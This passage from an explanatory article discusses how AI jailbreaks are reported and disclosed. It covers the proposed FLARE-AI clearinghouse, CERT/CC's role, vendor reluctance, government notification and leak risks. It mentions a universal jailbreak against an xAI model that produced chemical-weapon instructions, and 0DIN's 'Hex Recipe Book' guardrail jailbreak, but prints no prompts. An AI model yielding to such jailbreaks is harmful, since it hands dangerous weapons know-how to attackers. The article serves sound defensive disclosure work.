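Vendors can still ignore reports sent through either system. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for model problems. He included redacted evidence that the jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. FLARE-AI would have sent xAI the same evidence in a clearer format, without obliging the company to respond.

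Some companies may prefer not to reply. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a model's risks could later help people sue its developer for negligence. A dated report with a copy at CERT/CC creates part of that record whether or not the company answers, so the company has less reason to stay silent. But the prospect of such a record also gives companies a reason never to connect to FLARE-AI.

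Unlike CERT/CC, the clearinghouse could put pressure on companies by publishing how long each one takes to fix a jailbreak. Customers could then compare rivals, which might embarrass the slow ones. But the developers would be paying into the clearinghouse's fund, and a company with poor figures could stop contributing.

The plan to notify governments at the same time as vendors gives developers a stronger reason to hesitate. In June 2026, US officials acted on Amazon's report within about a day. An embargo restricts publication, but nothing in the proposal would stop an official from ordering a model offline while its developer was still working on a fix. Giving developers a short head start, except when attackers are already using the jailbreak, would probably make them more willing to join.

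Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, thinks FLARE-AI could be useful but told Knight that such projects often struggle with too many minor reports. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that reports of slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meaning. Gleave and Barton-Cooper would check finders' identities, which should reduce junk reports but would exclude people who want to stay anonymous. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional so that these people can report flaws, and AVID lists the finder in its drug case as anonymous.

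Chowdhury also warned that reporting schemes need credible organisations behind them. FLARE-AI meets that need better than most new projects, because CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since 1988. But CERT/CC may not have the staff to check large numbers of jailbreaks against many models, since it already turns away some valid reports for lack of time.

The most serious danger of wider reporting is that it will spread jailbreaks that still work. A report sent to a dozen organisations can leak from any of them, and a clearinghouse that stored every unfixed jailbreak would be a valuable target for thieves. FLARE-AI reduces the second risk by keeping no central store, but recipients still have copies. Longpre and colleagues propose limiting the damage by sending full technical details to developers and only information suitable for the public to incident databases. CERT/CC took a similar approach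 in April 2025, when it described both jailbreaks in a few sentences and published no prompts.

Releasing more than that has some benefit. 0DIN published its report *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Hex Recipe Book" Tactic* in full, explaining that it had already released a test for the jailbreak in Garak and PyRIT, free tools from NVIDIA and Microsoft for scanning models. Any developer, including small companies that no coordinator would think to notify, can now run that test on each new model. Attackers can also run it to learn which models still fail.
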